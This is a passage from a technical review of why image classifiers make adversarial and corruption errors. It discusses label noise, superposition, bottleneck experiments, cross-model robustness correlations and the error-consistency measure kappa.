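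If non-robust features are parts of visible ones, corruption and adversarial errors could involve the same feature. For example, blur might remove a cat's whiskers, and an attacker might add a trace of whiskers to a photo of a dog. This remains a guess because none of these teams tested their classifiers on corrupted images.

### Wrong labels in the training set

Adversarial errors can also come from wrong labels in the training data. Nakkiran shows this with an easy task, telling all-black pictures from all-white ones, with slight pixel noise and 10% of the labels wrong. On a scale where black is −1 and white is +1, a simple linear classifier can withstand any change of up to 0.9 per pixel. Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these pictures until it reproduced 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. A change of 0.01 per pixel was then enough to flip its answer on almost every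 test picture. The network was robust when Nakkiran stopped training after one pass through the data, before it had memorised the wrong labels.

Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020), in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, turned this idea into a theorem. Suppose one photograph of a dog in the training set is mislabelled "cat" and the network memorises it. The network then classifies a small region around that photograph as "cat", inside a larger region it classifies as "dog". A new photograph of a dog will hardly ever fall in the small region, so clean accuracy stays high, but an attacker can alter nearby photographs so that they do.

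For the theorem, divide the data into N balls of radius ρ, each containing images of only one class and at least a share p of the data. Let η be the share of training labels that are wrong, at random. If the number of training images is at least

(1 / ηp) × ln(N / δ)

then, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, every ball contains a mislabelled training image. Any two points in a ball are at most 2ρ apart. An attacker with a budget of 2ρ can therefore cause an error on every image in the balls, whatever kind of classifier it is, as long as it fits all the training labels.

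With 1,000 equally likely balls, 1% wrong labels and δ = 0.05, this takes about 990,000 images. The classifier could still have a clean error rate of zero, since it needs to be wrong only at the exact points it memorised. If it is wrong only there, random noise would practically never cause an error either. Memorised wrong labels could therefore cause adversarial errors that neither clean accuracy nor a noise test would reveal.

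The theorem probably explains only a small part of adversarial error on photographs. Two different pictures of dogs almost always differ by far more than 8/255 at some pixel, so a ball small enough for the usual perturbation budget would rarely contain more than one picture. Sanyal and colleagues accept that real networks are much more vulnerable than memorised labels alone would make them.

Their experiments still support the link. When they added wrong labels to MNIST and trained networks until they fitted every label, adversarial error rose with the share of wrong labels. They also found mislabelled images in the original training sets of MNIST and CIFAR-10. Adversarially trained networks failed to fit some of these, but they also failed to fit some correctly labelled images that were unusual for their class, such as a rare kind of dog. The test set contains unusual dogs too, so this may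 be one reason why adversarial training adds clean errors. Memorising odd training images seems to prevent some clean errors when the labels are right and to cause adversarial errors when they are wrong.

Removing the wrong labels was not enough to make networks robust. Sanyal and colleagues think the remaining weakness comes partly from the features networks learn. In support, they found that training on finer labels, with subclasses in place of broad classes, made networks more robust to attacks.

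Later work strengthens the theory but makes the practical effect less certain. *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) finds that fitting noise can raise adversarial error enormously even when the true relation between inputs and labels is robust. *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise* (2022) proves a stronger version of the theorem, but its experiments suggest that human labelling mistakes do less harm than random ones.

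Wrong labels could also lead to an undercount of bugs. Crawford and colleagues' copies all learned from the same training set, so they may all have memorised the same mislabelled images. If they did, they would share the resulting faults, and the score would count attacks that exploit those faults as attacks on useful features.

### Overlapping features inside the network

All of these causes start in the data. A different proposal places the fault in the way a network stores what it has learned. Inside a network, each layer describes the image as a list of numbers, h. Many researchers think of h as a sum of features, each with its own direction:

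h = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + a_M v_M

Here aᵢ is the strength of feature i in the image, and vᵢ is its direction, scaled to length 1. The directions can all be at right angles to each other only if M is no larger than the number of dimensions. Otherwise some of them must overlap, and the features are in superposition. ResNet-18, for example, calculates 1,000 ImageNet class scores from a layer with 512 dimensions.

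To read feature j, a later layer measures how far h extends along vⱼ. The result is

vⱼ · h = aⱼ + Σ over i ≠ j of aᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ)

The first term is the strength of the feature itself. The sum is interference from the other features whose directions overlap with its own. This interference is usually small because only a few features are active in any one image.

Suppose feature j overlaps with 50 others, and its dot product with each is 0.1. If an ordinary photograph contains two of the 50 at full strength, they add 0.2 to the reading for j. An attacker who can raise every feature by 0.1 increases the reading by 0.1 directly and by another 50 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.5 through the overlaps, which makes the attack six times as effective as it would be without overlap.

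Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the link between superposition and adversarial vulnerability in small networks that compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and then try to reconstruct them. Superposition means storing more features than there are dimensions, which these networks do when each feature is usually absent but not when every feature is always present. They trained 30 networks on inputs with different levels of sparsity and attacked each one with changes a tenth as long as a typical input. Vulnerability mostly rose with superposition, but it dipped where the networks stored features in pairs pointing in opposite directions, so the arrangement of the features matters as well as their number.

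The researchers then reversed the experiment and found that adversarial training made the small networks more robust and reduced superposition. In the networks they compared directly, interference was about twice as strong without adversarial training as with it. This is unusually good evidence because they could change either quantity and observe the effect on the other. But an "error" in these networks is a poor reconstruction, not a wrong label, and changing the sparsity also changes the inputs.

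Nobody can set the amount of superposition in a full-size image classifier, so Gorton and Lewis tested only whether robustness affects superposition in these networks. They used ResNet-18 networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet against attacks of different sizes. They then trained sparse autoencoders on the networks' internal activations. These autoencoders try to rebuild each set of activations from a few features in a large dictionary. The more robust the network, the more accurately the autoencoders rebuilt its activations. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition and say they can't think of another explanation.

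Yin and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks respond less to fine detail. The activations of such networks may therefore vary in fewer ways and be easier to rebuild, whether or not the features overlap less. Even if superposition did fall, the experiment would not show that superposition caused the adversarial errors, only that adversarial training reduces it.

### Predicting the attack

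In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) studied a task closer to classification. Each input contains some evidence for each of k classes, and the correct label is the class with the most evidence. The network compresses the input to m numbers with a table of weights W, then calculates a score for each class c from a direction w_c. Because the labelling rule is known, the researchers could recalculate the correct label after every attack and discard any attacks that had changed it.

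If an attacker adds δ to the input, the score of the wrong class t rises relative to that of the correct class s by

(w_t − w_s) · Wδ

For a change of fixed length, this is largest when δ points in the direction Wᵀ(w_t − w_s). Each part of the input therefore changes in proportion to its class's overlap with the direction from s to t. The team compared this prediction with the changes that PGD found, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and about 0 for unrelated ones. The similarity was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in 10 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions.

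In a linear network like this one, the predicted direction is also the gradient of the difference between the two scores, which is nearly what PGD follows. The predicted direction and PGD's direction should therefore agree closely with or without superposition, so these figures are weaker evidence than they look.

Removing the compression is a better test. When m equalled k, the network learned a separate direction for each class, and 1,000 attempts at every tested budget produced no adversarial errors. Adding classes while keeping m fixed increased adversarial errors. The table shows the percentage of inputs that the networks labelled correctly under attack.

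| Classes per dimension | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network with 2 dimensions | 98.7 | 75.8 | 31.0 | 11.1 |
| Network with 5 dimensions | 92.0 | 87.2 | 59.0 | 33.5 |

(The figures for one class per dimension are below 100% even though no attack succeeded, perhaps because this measure keeps the original label when an attack really changes the class.)

More classes also make the task harder, but that can hardly explain a drop from 98.7% to 31.0% between two classes and six. In this toy task, compression causes adversarial errors, and it may cause clean errors too. An uncompressed network can represent the labelling rule exactly, and a classifier that has learned the exact rule makes no errors. The compressed networks only approximate the rule, and the team reports clean accuracy above 95%, but not perfect accuracy.

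Superposition may also explain why attacks transfer between networks. Networks trained from different random starts arranged their features differently when the evidence for different classes was uncorrelated, and 5% of attacks transferred. That rose to 98% when strong correlations forced the networks into nearly the same arrangement. This fits the results of Ilyas and colleagues, since networks that learn the same patterns from the same data may also store them in the same way.

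### Overlap in image classifiers

To test the idea on photographs, Stevinson and colleagues inserted a narrow bottleneck layer just before the class scores of a vision transformer. For each successful attack, they measured how far the pixel changes pushed the image towards each class. They then correlated this pattern with the overlaps between the class directions, leaving out the original class and the wrong one. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 with a bottleneck of 2 dimensions and 0.16 with 10. On CIFAR-100, it fell from 0.61 with 20 dimensions to 0.34 with 100.

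This follows partly from the design, because with a two-dimensional bottleneck all ten class scores depend on the same two numbers, so an attack that raises one score must move the others in a fixed pattern. The correlation shows that attacks pass through the overlaps, but it doesn't show that the overlaps make attacks easier.

A less artificial experiment used no bottleneck. The team instead raised the weight decay, a common training setting that keeps weights small, from 0.1 to 2.0. The number of dimensions the network effectively used fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. A routine training choice can therefore produce the same pattern as a bottleneck, though the same caution about interpreting the correlation applies.

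Stevinson and colleagues found that networks trained only on CIFAR-10, whatever their random start, represented classes that look alike, such as cat and dog, in similar directions. But when they started from a transformer pretrained on millions of other images, its accuracy was close to 100% and the arrangement of the classes varied at random. They suggest that the overlaps reflect which classes are hard for a network to tell apart. If so, clean and adversarial confusions between cats and dogs could both occur because the network never learned to separate the two properly.

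### Corruption and attack through the same bottleneck

A narrow bottleneck also leaves the network less room for information, which alone might make it fragile. To rule this out, Stevinson and colleagues tested the CIFAR-10 transformers on the 15 corruptions of CIFAR-10-C and under PGD attacks with a budget of 2/255. This is the most direct attempt in this literature to separate corruption errors from adversarial ones by changing a network's internals. The last two columns, calculated from the others, show how much clean accuracy each network kept. All figures are percentages.

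| Bottleneck | Clean | Corrupted | Under attack | Kept under corruption | Kept under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 dimensions | 89.1 | 77.2 | 13.8 | 87 | 15 |
| 5 dimensions | 87.5 | 74.8 | 13.4 | 85 | 15 |
| 3 dimensions | 78.2 | 66.5 | 12.9 | 85 | 16 |
| 2 dimensions | 57.6 | 50.2 | 11.5 | 87 | 20 |

As the bottleneck tightened, clean accuracy fell and accuracy on corrupted images fell by 27 points. Accuracy under attack was low throughout and fell by only 2.3 points. Stevinson and colleagues argue that a general loss of capacity would have lowered both corruption accuracy and accuracy under attack, and they conclude that adversarial errors come from a specific geometric fault.

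Accuracy under attack was already too low to fall much. Even the network with the widest bottleneck scored only 13.8%, and guessing gets 10%. An attack can push accuracy below 10%, as the 0.7% in Crawford and colleagues' results shows, but a score of 13.8% cannot drop by 27 points. So if the bottleneck had harmed robustness to attacks as much as it harmed accuracy on corrupted images, this test could not have shown it.

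Superposition also doesn't easily explain the flat result. The average overlap between class directions was about five times as large with 2 dimensions as with 10, so attacks should have succeeded more often with 2. Yet the share of correctly classified images that the attack could flip was slightly lower with 2 dimensions, at about 80% compared with 85% with 10. Since the attack flipped about 85% even when the overlap was smallest, most of the weakness in these transformers probably has a cause other than crowding in the last layer. The team claims only that superposition is sufficient to cause adversarial errors, not that it is necessary.

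Every network kept 85% to 87% of its clean accuracy on corrupted images, whatever the width of its bottleneck. The bottleneck therefore seems to have added corruption errors only by adding clean errors, without making the networks more sensitive to corruption. A narrow last layer is a shared cause of clean and corruption errors in the practical sense that widening it reduces both.

A weaker attack would make the comparison fairer. Its budget should leave the widest network with perhaps half its clean accuracy, so that accuracy under attack could rise or fall. The team's ResNet-50 networks would be better subjects than the transformers, because their clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed between 94.5% and 97.2% while the overlap changed fivefold. Any change in corruption or adversarial errors would then be hard to attribute to clean errors.

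### Noise and blur inside a network

The bottleneck experiment counts errors on corrupted images but doesn't show how corruption produces them. One possible explanation comes from Zhang, Wang and Zhao's activation maps, in which corruption often shifted or broke up the regions that supported a class. *How Do Deep Networks Encode and Selectively Use Information?* (Shu, 2026) looked at how a network combines its evidence.

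Shu used a ResNet-18 that identifies breeds of cats and dogs. Its last layer has 512 channels, and each class score is a weighted sum of them. Some channels have positive weights and raise the score, while others have negative weights and lower it. Shu made small changes to either the animal or the background and measured their effect on the score through each group. In its simplest form, the measure is

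R = (P + N)² / (P² + N²)

where P is the effect through the channels with positive weights and N is the effect through those with negative weights. R is above 1 when the two effects reinforce each other and below 1 when they partly cancel.

On 444 clean photographs, R averaged 1.09 for changes to the animal and 0.91 for changes to the background. The network therefore still represents the background in its last layer but cancels some of the background's influence on the answer. Shu then added noise or blur to the same photographs. The table shows the results at the highest severity.

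| Images | Accuracy | R, animal | R, background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 87.6% | 1.09 | 0.91 |
| Noise | 34.7% | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| Blur | 25.9% | 0.90 | 0.62 |

Under both corruptions, the effects of changes to the animal cancelled as well, so the network no longer reinforced evidence from the animal. R is a ratio and can fall while the net effect grows, so the lower R for the background is not necessarily an improvement. For example, if P goes from 3 to 6 and N from −1 to −3, R falls from 0.4 to 0.2 while the net effect grows from 2 to 3. Something similar happened under blur, where the squared net effect of background changes rose by 59%, so the network became more sensitive to the background even though its two groups of channels opposed each other more strongly.

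This is a plausible explanation of how blur leads to a wrong label, but the evidence only shows that accuracy and R changed together. Shu did not restore the original balance to see whether accuracy recovered. The measurements are also for the class that the network predicted for the clean photograph, which is often not the class it predicts after corruption. Repeating them on attacked images would show whether attacks upset the same balance.

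Shu did intervene in another experiment, on clean images and a vision transformer, by picking a group of 384 units and making its response to background changes 10% weaker. The background then had more influence, on average, on the choice between an American coot and a brambling, and less on the choice between a black swan and a ruffed grouse. The effects were tiny, but both came from the same run of the network, so the same units can suppress the background's influence for one pair of classes and add to it for another. Repairing one part of a network might therefore remove errors between some classes and create errors between others.

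## Comparisons across many models and of errors on the same images

If one fault causes two kinds of error, networks with more of that fault should make more errors of both kinds. Within a single network, the two kinds should also tend to occur on the same images. Researchers can check the first prediction with a few scores from each of many networks, but to check the second they need to know which images each network got wrong.

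### Scores for 326 models

Hesse and colleagues made the first kind of comparison on a large scale. For each of their 326 models, they divided accuracy on altered images by clean accuracy, A:

corruption robustness = (accuracy on ImageNet-C) / A

adversarial robustness = √[ (accuracy under FGSM / A) × (accuracy under PGD / A) ]

FGSM, the fast gradient sign method, is a one-step relative of PGD. Both attacks used 8/255, and PGD took ten steps.

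Dividing by A is meant to keep clean errors out of the score, but for corruption it does so only roughly. In the hypothetical thousand images, the score is 650 / 800, or 0.81, but the model got 40 of those 650 wrong before corruption, so only 76% of its original right answers stayed right. The adversarial score can be moderate even when a model fails almost completely under the stronger attack. For example, a model that keeps 25% of its accuracy under FGSM and 4% under PGD scores 10%.

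The team then calculated rank correlations, which are 1 if two scores put the models in the same order, −1 if the orders are opposite, and about 0 if they are unrelated. More accurate models tended to be more robust to attacks. Adversarial and corruption robustness were not significantly correlated (p = 0.84, meaning that unrelated scores would correlate at least this strongly 84% of the time). But when the team put together a smaller pool of models like one from earlier work, the correlation was 0.65.

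Models with better object focus tended to have higher clean accuracy and to be more robust to both attacks and corruptions. Object focus measures how little a model's accuracy drops when the background of a photograph comes from a different class than the object instead of the same class. Reliance on backgrounds may therefore be a shared cause of all three kinds of error, but the pattern may also arise because better models improve in many ways at once.

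### How the choice of models changes the correlation

The smaller pool ranged from old VGG networks to recent ConvNeXts and vision transformers, and general progress across such a range can raise both kinds of robustness. The full set has many more models whose training increased the difference between the two.

A few such models can nearly eliminate a correlation. If eight models have the same order on both scores, their rank correlation is 1. Adding two models that do better than all eight under attack but worse than all eight under corruption lowers it to 0.03.

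Hesse and colleagues also compared groups of similar models that differed mainly in one respect. The table gives the average share of clean accuracy that each group kept, without and with the change.

| Change | Kept under attack | Kept under corruption |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer instead of convolutional network | 0.11 → 0.20 | 0.62 → 0.69 |
| Pretraining without labels, then training the whole network | 0.16 → 0.24 | 0.67 → 0.73 |
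| B-cos layers, designed to make networks easier to interpret | 0.07 → 0.02 | 0.58 → 0.26 |
| Larger training set, convolutional networks | 0.14 → 0.15 | 0.67 → 0.71 |
| Larger training set, transformers | 0.21 → 0.17 | 0.69 → 0.75 |
| Extra training images without labels | 0.13 → 0.20 | 0.58 → 0.45 |
| Adversarial training | 0.12 → 0.52 | 0.66 → 0.62 |
| A1, a 600-epoch training recipe | 0.12 → 0.47 | 0.50 → 0.06 |

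The two scores move in the same direction in the first four rows and in opposite directions in the last four. If the models in a pool differ mainly in the ways shown in the first four rows, the scores will be positively correlated. Adding enough models that differ in the ways shown in the last four will cancel the correlation.

Training on more data, the most obvious general remedy, made both convolutional networks and transformers more robust to corruptions, but it made transformers less robust to attacks. The evidence for that drop is weak (p < 0.2), and the gains for convolutional networks were not significant for either corruptions or attacks.

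The correlation between adversarial and corruption robustness also differed within subgroups of models, and was positive among transformers but negative among convolutional networks. The negative correlation appeared only among convolutional networks trained on the standard 1,000-class ImageNet, not among those trained on a larger version with about 21,000 classes.

The A1 recipe and two shorter versions of it may explain much of this. They account for up to 57 of the 326 models, and the averages for these models are extreme on both scores. The recipe comes from a paper about ResNets, a family of convolutional networks.

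Their robustness to attacks is probably not real, however. Hesse and colleagues repeated the measurements with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that includes one that doesn't use gradients. The A1 models kept only 5% of their accuracy, compared with 3% for ordinary versions and 68% for adversarially trained ones. FGSM and PGD had apparently missed errors that AutoAttack found. In the comparison of robustness profiles at the start, a RegNet seemed to keep 68% of its accuracy under attack. That figure is doubtful too, because the RegNet was also trained with a 600-epoch recipe.

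Switching to AutoAttack did not change any of the team's statistically significant correlations. But AutoAttack reduced nearly every model without adversarial training to below 10% accuracy, so most of the ranking depends on small differences between very low scores. The lack of correlation is good evidence that the two kinds of robustness don't simply rise together, but it does little to show that they have nothing in common.

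### Similarity to human vision

People handle faint adversarial changes easily and cope with many corruptions, so models that process images more like people might be more robust to both. Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025), in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, tested this idea for adversarial attacks. They ran AutoAttack on 118 models from Brain-Score, a collection of benchmarks that compare models with primate brains and human behaviour. The attack budgets of 0.25/255, 0.5/255 and 1/255 were small enough to leave a wide spread of accuracies, instead of pushing nearly every model close to zero.

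They averaged the 106 benchmarks within three groups. Similarity to brain recordings explained at most 13% of the variation in accuracy under attack. Similarity to human behaviour explained 7%, and the relation was significant only at the smallest attack budget. The third group covers engineering tasks, including tests on distorted images, such as images with reduced contrast, so it comes closest to a test of corruption robustness. Scores on this group explained up to 27% of the variation at the two smaller budgets and had no significant relation at the largest.

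Even the 27% may overstate the connection. Hoak and colleagues did not divide by clean accuracy, and at a budget of 0.25/255 many errors under attack may be clean errors. A model that is better on ordinary photographs would then score higher on both measures. As the budget grows, clean errors make up less of the total, which could be why the connection disappears.

Some individual benchmarks predicted resistance to attacks better than the averages did. Among the best were tests on pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. Models that classified these pictures by shape tended to resist attacks. Hesse and colleagues found the same correlation, but also that adversarial training raised the share of decisions based on shape from 29% to 72%. Adversarially trained models could therefore produce the correlation even if relying on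 shape gives no protection.

### Error consistency

Scores for whole models can't show whether two kinds of error occur on the same images. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) introduced a measure of this overlap, error consistency, in *Beyond Accuracy: Quantifying Trial-by-Trial Behaviour of CNNs and Humans*. They designed it to compare two observers classifying the same images, such as two networks or a network and a person. It works equally well for comparing one network's errors on the same images before and after they are altered.

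Two sets of answers agree on an image if both are right or both are wrong. Let c_obs be the share of images on which they agree. If the two error rates are e₁ and e₂ and the errors are unrelated, the expected share is

c_exp = e₁e₂ + (1 − e₁)(1 − e₂)

and error consistency is

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

It is 0 when the errors are unrelated and 1 when they fall on exactly the same images. It depends only on whether each answer is right or wrong, so two different wrong labels for an image count as agreement.

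Suppose a network mislabels 200 of 1,000 images when they are clean and 400 when they are corrupted, and 160 images are in both groups:

| | Wrong when corrupted | Right when corrupted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong when clean | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Right when clean | 240 | 560 | 800 |
| Total | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |

The answers agree on 720 images, so c_obs is 0.72. If the errors were unrelated, the expected agreement would be 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.56. Error consistency is therefore (0.72 − 0.56) / (1 − 0.56), or about 0.36.

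κ cannot reach 1 here because there are 200 more corruption errors than clean errors. If all 200 clean errors were also corruption errors, agreement would be 0.80 and κ would be 0.55. With as little overlap as possible, κ would be −0.36. The observed value is two thirds of the way from 0, which indicates no relation, to the maximum of 0.55.

κ is useless for comparing clean and adversarial errors because it depends only on the two error rates. The adversarial errors include all the clean errors, so the overlap is always the largest that the error rates allow. With 200 clean errors and 300 errors under a weak attack, κ is 0.74. It falls to 0.19 with 700 errors under a stronger attack, and to 0 if the attack succeeds on every image.

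### What κ means and how many images it takes

Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, give κ a more concrete meaning. Imagine that the second set of results copies the first on a random share of the images and is independent on the rest. If both sets have the same accuracy, κ equals the share copied. If the accuracies differ, κ is that share multiplied by a factor that depends on the mismatch:

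κ = p_copy × [1 − e₁² − (1 − e₁)²] / (1 − c_exp)

p_copy is the share copied, and e₁ is the error rate of the set being copied. In the example, the factor is 0.32 / 0.44, so p_copy is 0.5. The corrupted results look as if the network had kept its clean result, right or wrong, on half of the images and had a 60% error rate on the other half, regardless of the clean result. In the other direction, the clean results look as if they copied only a third of the corrupted ones. The factor equals 1 when the set being copied has a 50% error rate, so Klein and colleagues recommend aiming for that error rate in the reference set when comparing models of different accuracy.

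A second problem is sampling error. Klein and colleagues estimate it by bootstrapping, repeatedly drawing a new sample of the same size from the tested images, with repeats allowed, and recalculating κ each time. With 400 images, the 95% interval is still about 0.2 wide. They recommend using at least 1,000 images, with accuracy around 75% and no higher than 90%. If one set of results has no errors, κ is 0 regardless of the other set.

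The interval for the 1,000 images above runs from about 0.31 to 0.42 by the standard large-sample formula. With 160 images, a common number in experiments with people, it would run from 0.23 to 0.50. A comparison of one network's clean and corruption errors doesn't need human volunteers, so it can use all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, which would make the interval less than 0.02 wide.

### Networks compared with networks and with people

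Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann compared 16 convolutional networks with human observers on line drawings, silhouettes and pictures with conflicting shape and texture. The networks' errors agreed with each other more than people's did, even between networks with quite different designs. The highest κ, 0.79, was between DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18 on line drawings. On the conflicting pictures, κ averaged 0.33 between two people and 0.07 between ResNet-50 and a person.

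A shared weakness could explain why the networks agree. They were all trained on ImageNet, and a network that relies on texture will have trouble with any picture that lacks it. People can recognize most of these pictures, so missing information doesn't explain why they are hard for networks. Human answers are a useful control because they help separate images that are hard for everyone from images that are hard only for networks.

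Models may agree less on unmodified photographs once the labels are corrected. On Vasudevan and colleagues' 20,000 images, Greedy Soups made 169 of ViT-3B's 378 real mistakes and 170 others, which gives a κ of about 0.46. Both models' accuracy is far above the recommended limit of 90%, but the large number of images partly compensates. Using ImageNet's original labels would probably raise κ, because networks often give the same right answer to a mislabelled photograph, which would count as a shared error.

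Klein and colleagues reanalysed a benchmark that compares 52 models with people on 17 kinds of altered image. The gap between human–human and human–model agreement was still present, but every model's interval overlapped with its neighbours', so most of the ranking was uncertain. Many of the models also had very different accuracies from the people, which limits κ regardless of strategy.

Newer models make fewer errors than people on some corruptions, but not necessarily the same errors. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) tests models on six artificial distortions, including replacing an image with a mosaic of other photographs and covering it with stickers. It uses artificial distortions because models now train on huge collections of web images, which already contain blur, noise and JPEG damage. A good score on ImageNet-C may therefore come from having seen the corruptions before.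 This also complicates the comparison of 326 models, since more training data can improve corruption robustness just by including more corrupted images.

The best of Li and colleagues' 58 vision models labelled 67.5% of the distorted images correctly, with 16 classes to choose from. The best of 19 people labelled 55.2% correctly, and the average was 47.0%. In the results figure, κ between models and people ranged from 0.15 to 0.45, although the paper's main text gives 0 to 0.4. The researchers conclude that the models succeed by using different strategies from people's. For example, when stickers hide almost the whole object, some models seem to use the background that is still visible.

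The range is hard to judge because, with accuracies of 67.5% and 47.0%, κ could not exceed about 0.60 even if the errors overlapped as much as possible. Each image also had only one human answer, so the team couldn't measure how well people agree on these distortions. On the pictures with conflicting shape and texture, κ between two people was only 0.33.

In Li and colleagues' results, a ResNet-50 trained with the A1 recipe labelled 19.9% of the LAION-C images correctly, about the same as two DenseNets (19.2% and 20.0%). LAION-C uses different corruptions from ImageNet-C, but A1 evidently doesn't make a network unusually fragile to all corruptions.

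Athreya and Malladi (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, tested 45 newer models on 80 silhouettes, using published answers from ten people. Thirty-four models were more accurate than the people, but only four of those agreed with human errors as much as people agree with each other. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest agreement with human errors (κ), though the order at the top is uncertain because there were few images. In 37% of all pairs of models, the more accurate model had the lower κ, so a model can become more accurate without its remaining errors becoming more like people's.

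### Following right and wrong answers under corruption

The comparisons above are between observers. In *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, Sui, Li and colleagues (2025) instead compared each model's answers before and after corruption. They tested 13 vision-language models, which take a picture and a written question and, in this study, choose from a list of answers. For each of 849 questions, they corrupted the picture in 19 ways at five severities and changed nothing else. The table gives the share of all clean–corrupted pairs in each group.

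| | Wrong when corrupted | Right when corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong when clean | 43.2% | 4.8% |
| Right when clean | 12.0% | 39.9% |

Corruption lowered accuracy by about 7 points, from 52% to 45%. It made 23% of the initially correct answers wrong and corrected 10% of the initially wrong ones.

These shares give a κ of 0.66 between clean and corruption errors, and the maximum possible with these two accuracies is 0.86, so the errors overlap heavily in this test. This may be partly because the question and the options stay the same. A model that misinterprets the question, or makes little use of the picture, will tend to give the same wrong answer however the picture is changed. Pooling models of different accuracy also raises κ slightly, because weak models are wrong more often under both conditions.

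By contrast, the way the questions were chosen probably lowered κ. Sui and colleagues started with 4,000 questions and kept those that were varied enough and on which corruption changed the answers of three small models. Corruption would probably change fewer answers in an ordinary set of questions.

On average, corruption changed about 24% of a model's answers. Subtracting the changes in the table leaves the cases where one wrong answer replaced another, about 7% of all pairs. Corruption therefore changed about 24% of the initially wrong answers and 23% of the initially right ones, so on this evidence wrong answers are about as likely to change as right ones.

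Sui and colleagues interpret the improvement in some answers as instability, and the similar rates of change support this interpretation. About 41% of the wrong answers that changed became right, compared with the third expected from random switching among four options. Stronger corruption made more right answers wrong and also more wrong answers right.

### Testing whether the same images are fragile

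None of these comparisons tests whether images close to a clean error are also the easiest to attack or corrupt. Ford and colleagues come closest by comparing each image's noise tolerance with its distance to an adversarial error, but they leave out clean errors and corruptions such as fog.

A fuller test could start with the images that one network labels correctly. Researchers would train, say, 20 more copies of the network from different random starts and count how many mislabel each unmodified image. An image that 12 of the 20 mislabel is close to being a clean error, even though the original network gets it right. The researchers would then attack and corrupt the images and check whether the original network fails most often on those with high counts.

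The attack should be weak enough to cause about as many new errors as the corruption. Suppose the original network labels 800 images correctly and fog makes 190 of them newly wrong. If the attack made 500 wrong, κ between the two sets of errors could not exceed 0.32. Reducing the attack budget until it also made 190 wrong would let κ reach 1, and κ would then equal the share of results copied from one condition to the other.

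A high κ could still have a simple cause. In some images the true class scores only slightly higher than the next one, and almost any disturbance will flip these narrow-margin images first. Suppose 200 of the 800 images have narrow margins, and fog and the attack each flip 130 of them and 60 of the other 600. If the two sets of failures are unrelated within each group, the expected overlap is 84.5 narrow-margin images and 6 others, about 90 in total. A calculation that ignores margins would give an expected overlap of only 45 and a κ of 0.31, even though fog and the attack might be exploiting entirely different features.

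A narrow margin is, in a sense, a shared cause, since widening it should help against both fog and the attack. But this doesn't explain why the margin is narrow or which features each change affects. The researchers should calculate κ separately for images with similar margins. If κ stays well above zero, fog and the attack have something more specific in common. They could then check whether the two changes lead to the same wrong label, which κ ignores. A shared label such as "wolf" for a husky would narrow the search to patterns that distinguish those two classes, though it wouldn't identify the feature.

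The test should also exclude photographs with wrong labels and compare the classifiers' errors with people's. People could label a sample of the images with and without fog, seeing each image only briefly so that they make enough errors to compare. If the overlap remains among images that people find easy, it is less likely to come from hidden objects or missing information. Repeating the test with blur, noise and low contrast would show whether the overlap depends on the type of corruption, as the effects of adversarial training do.
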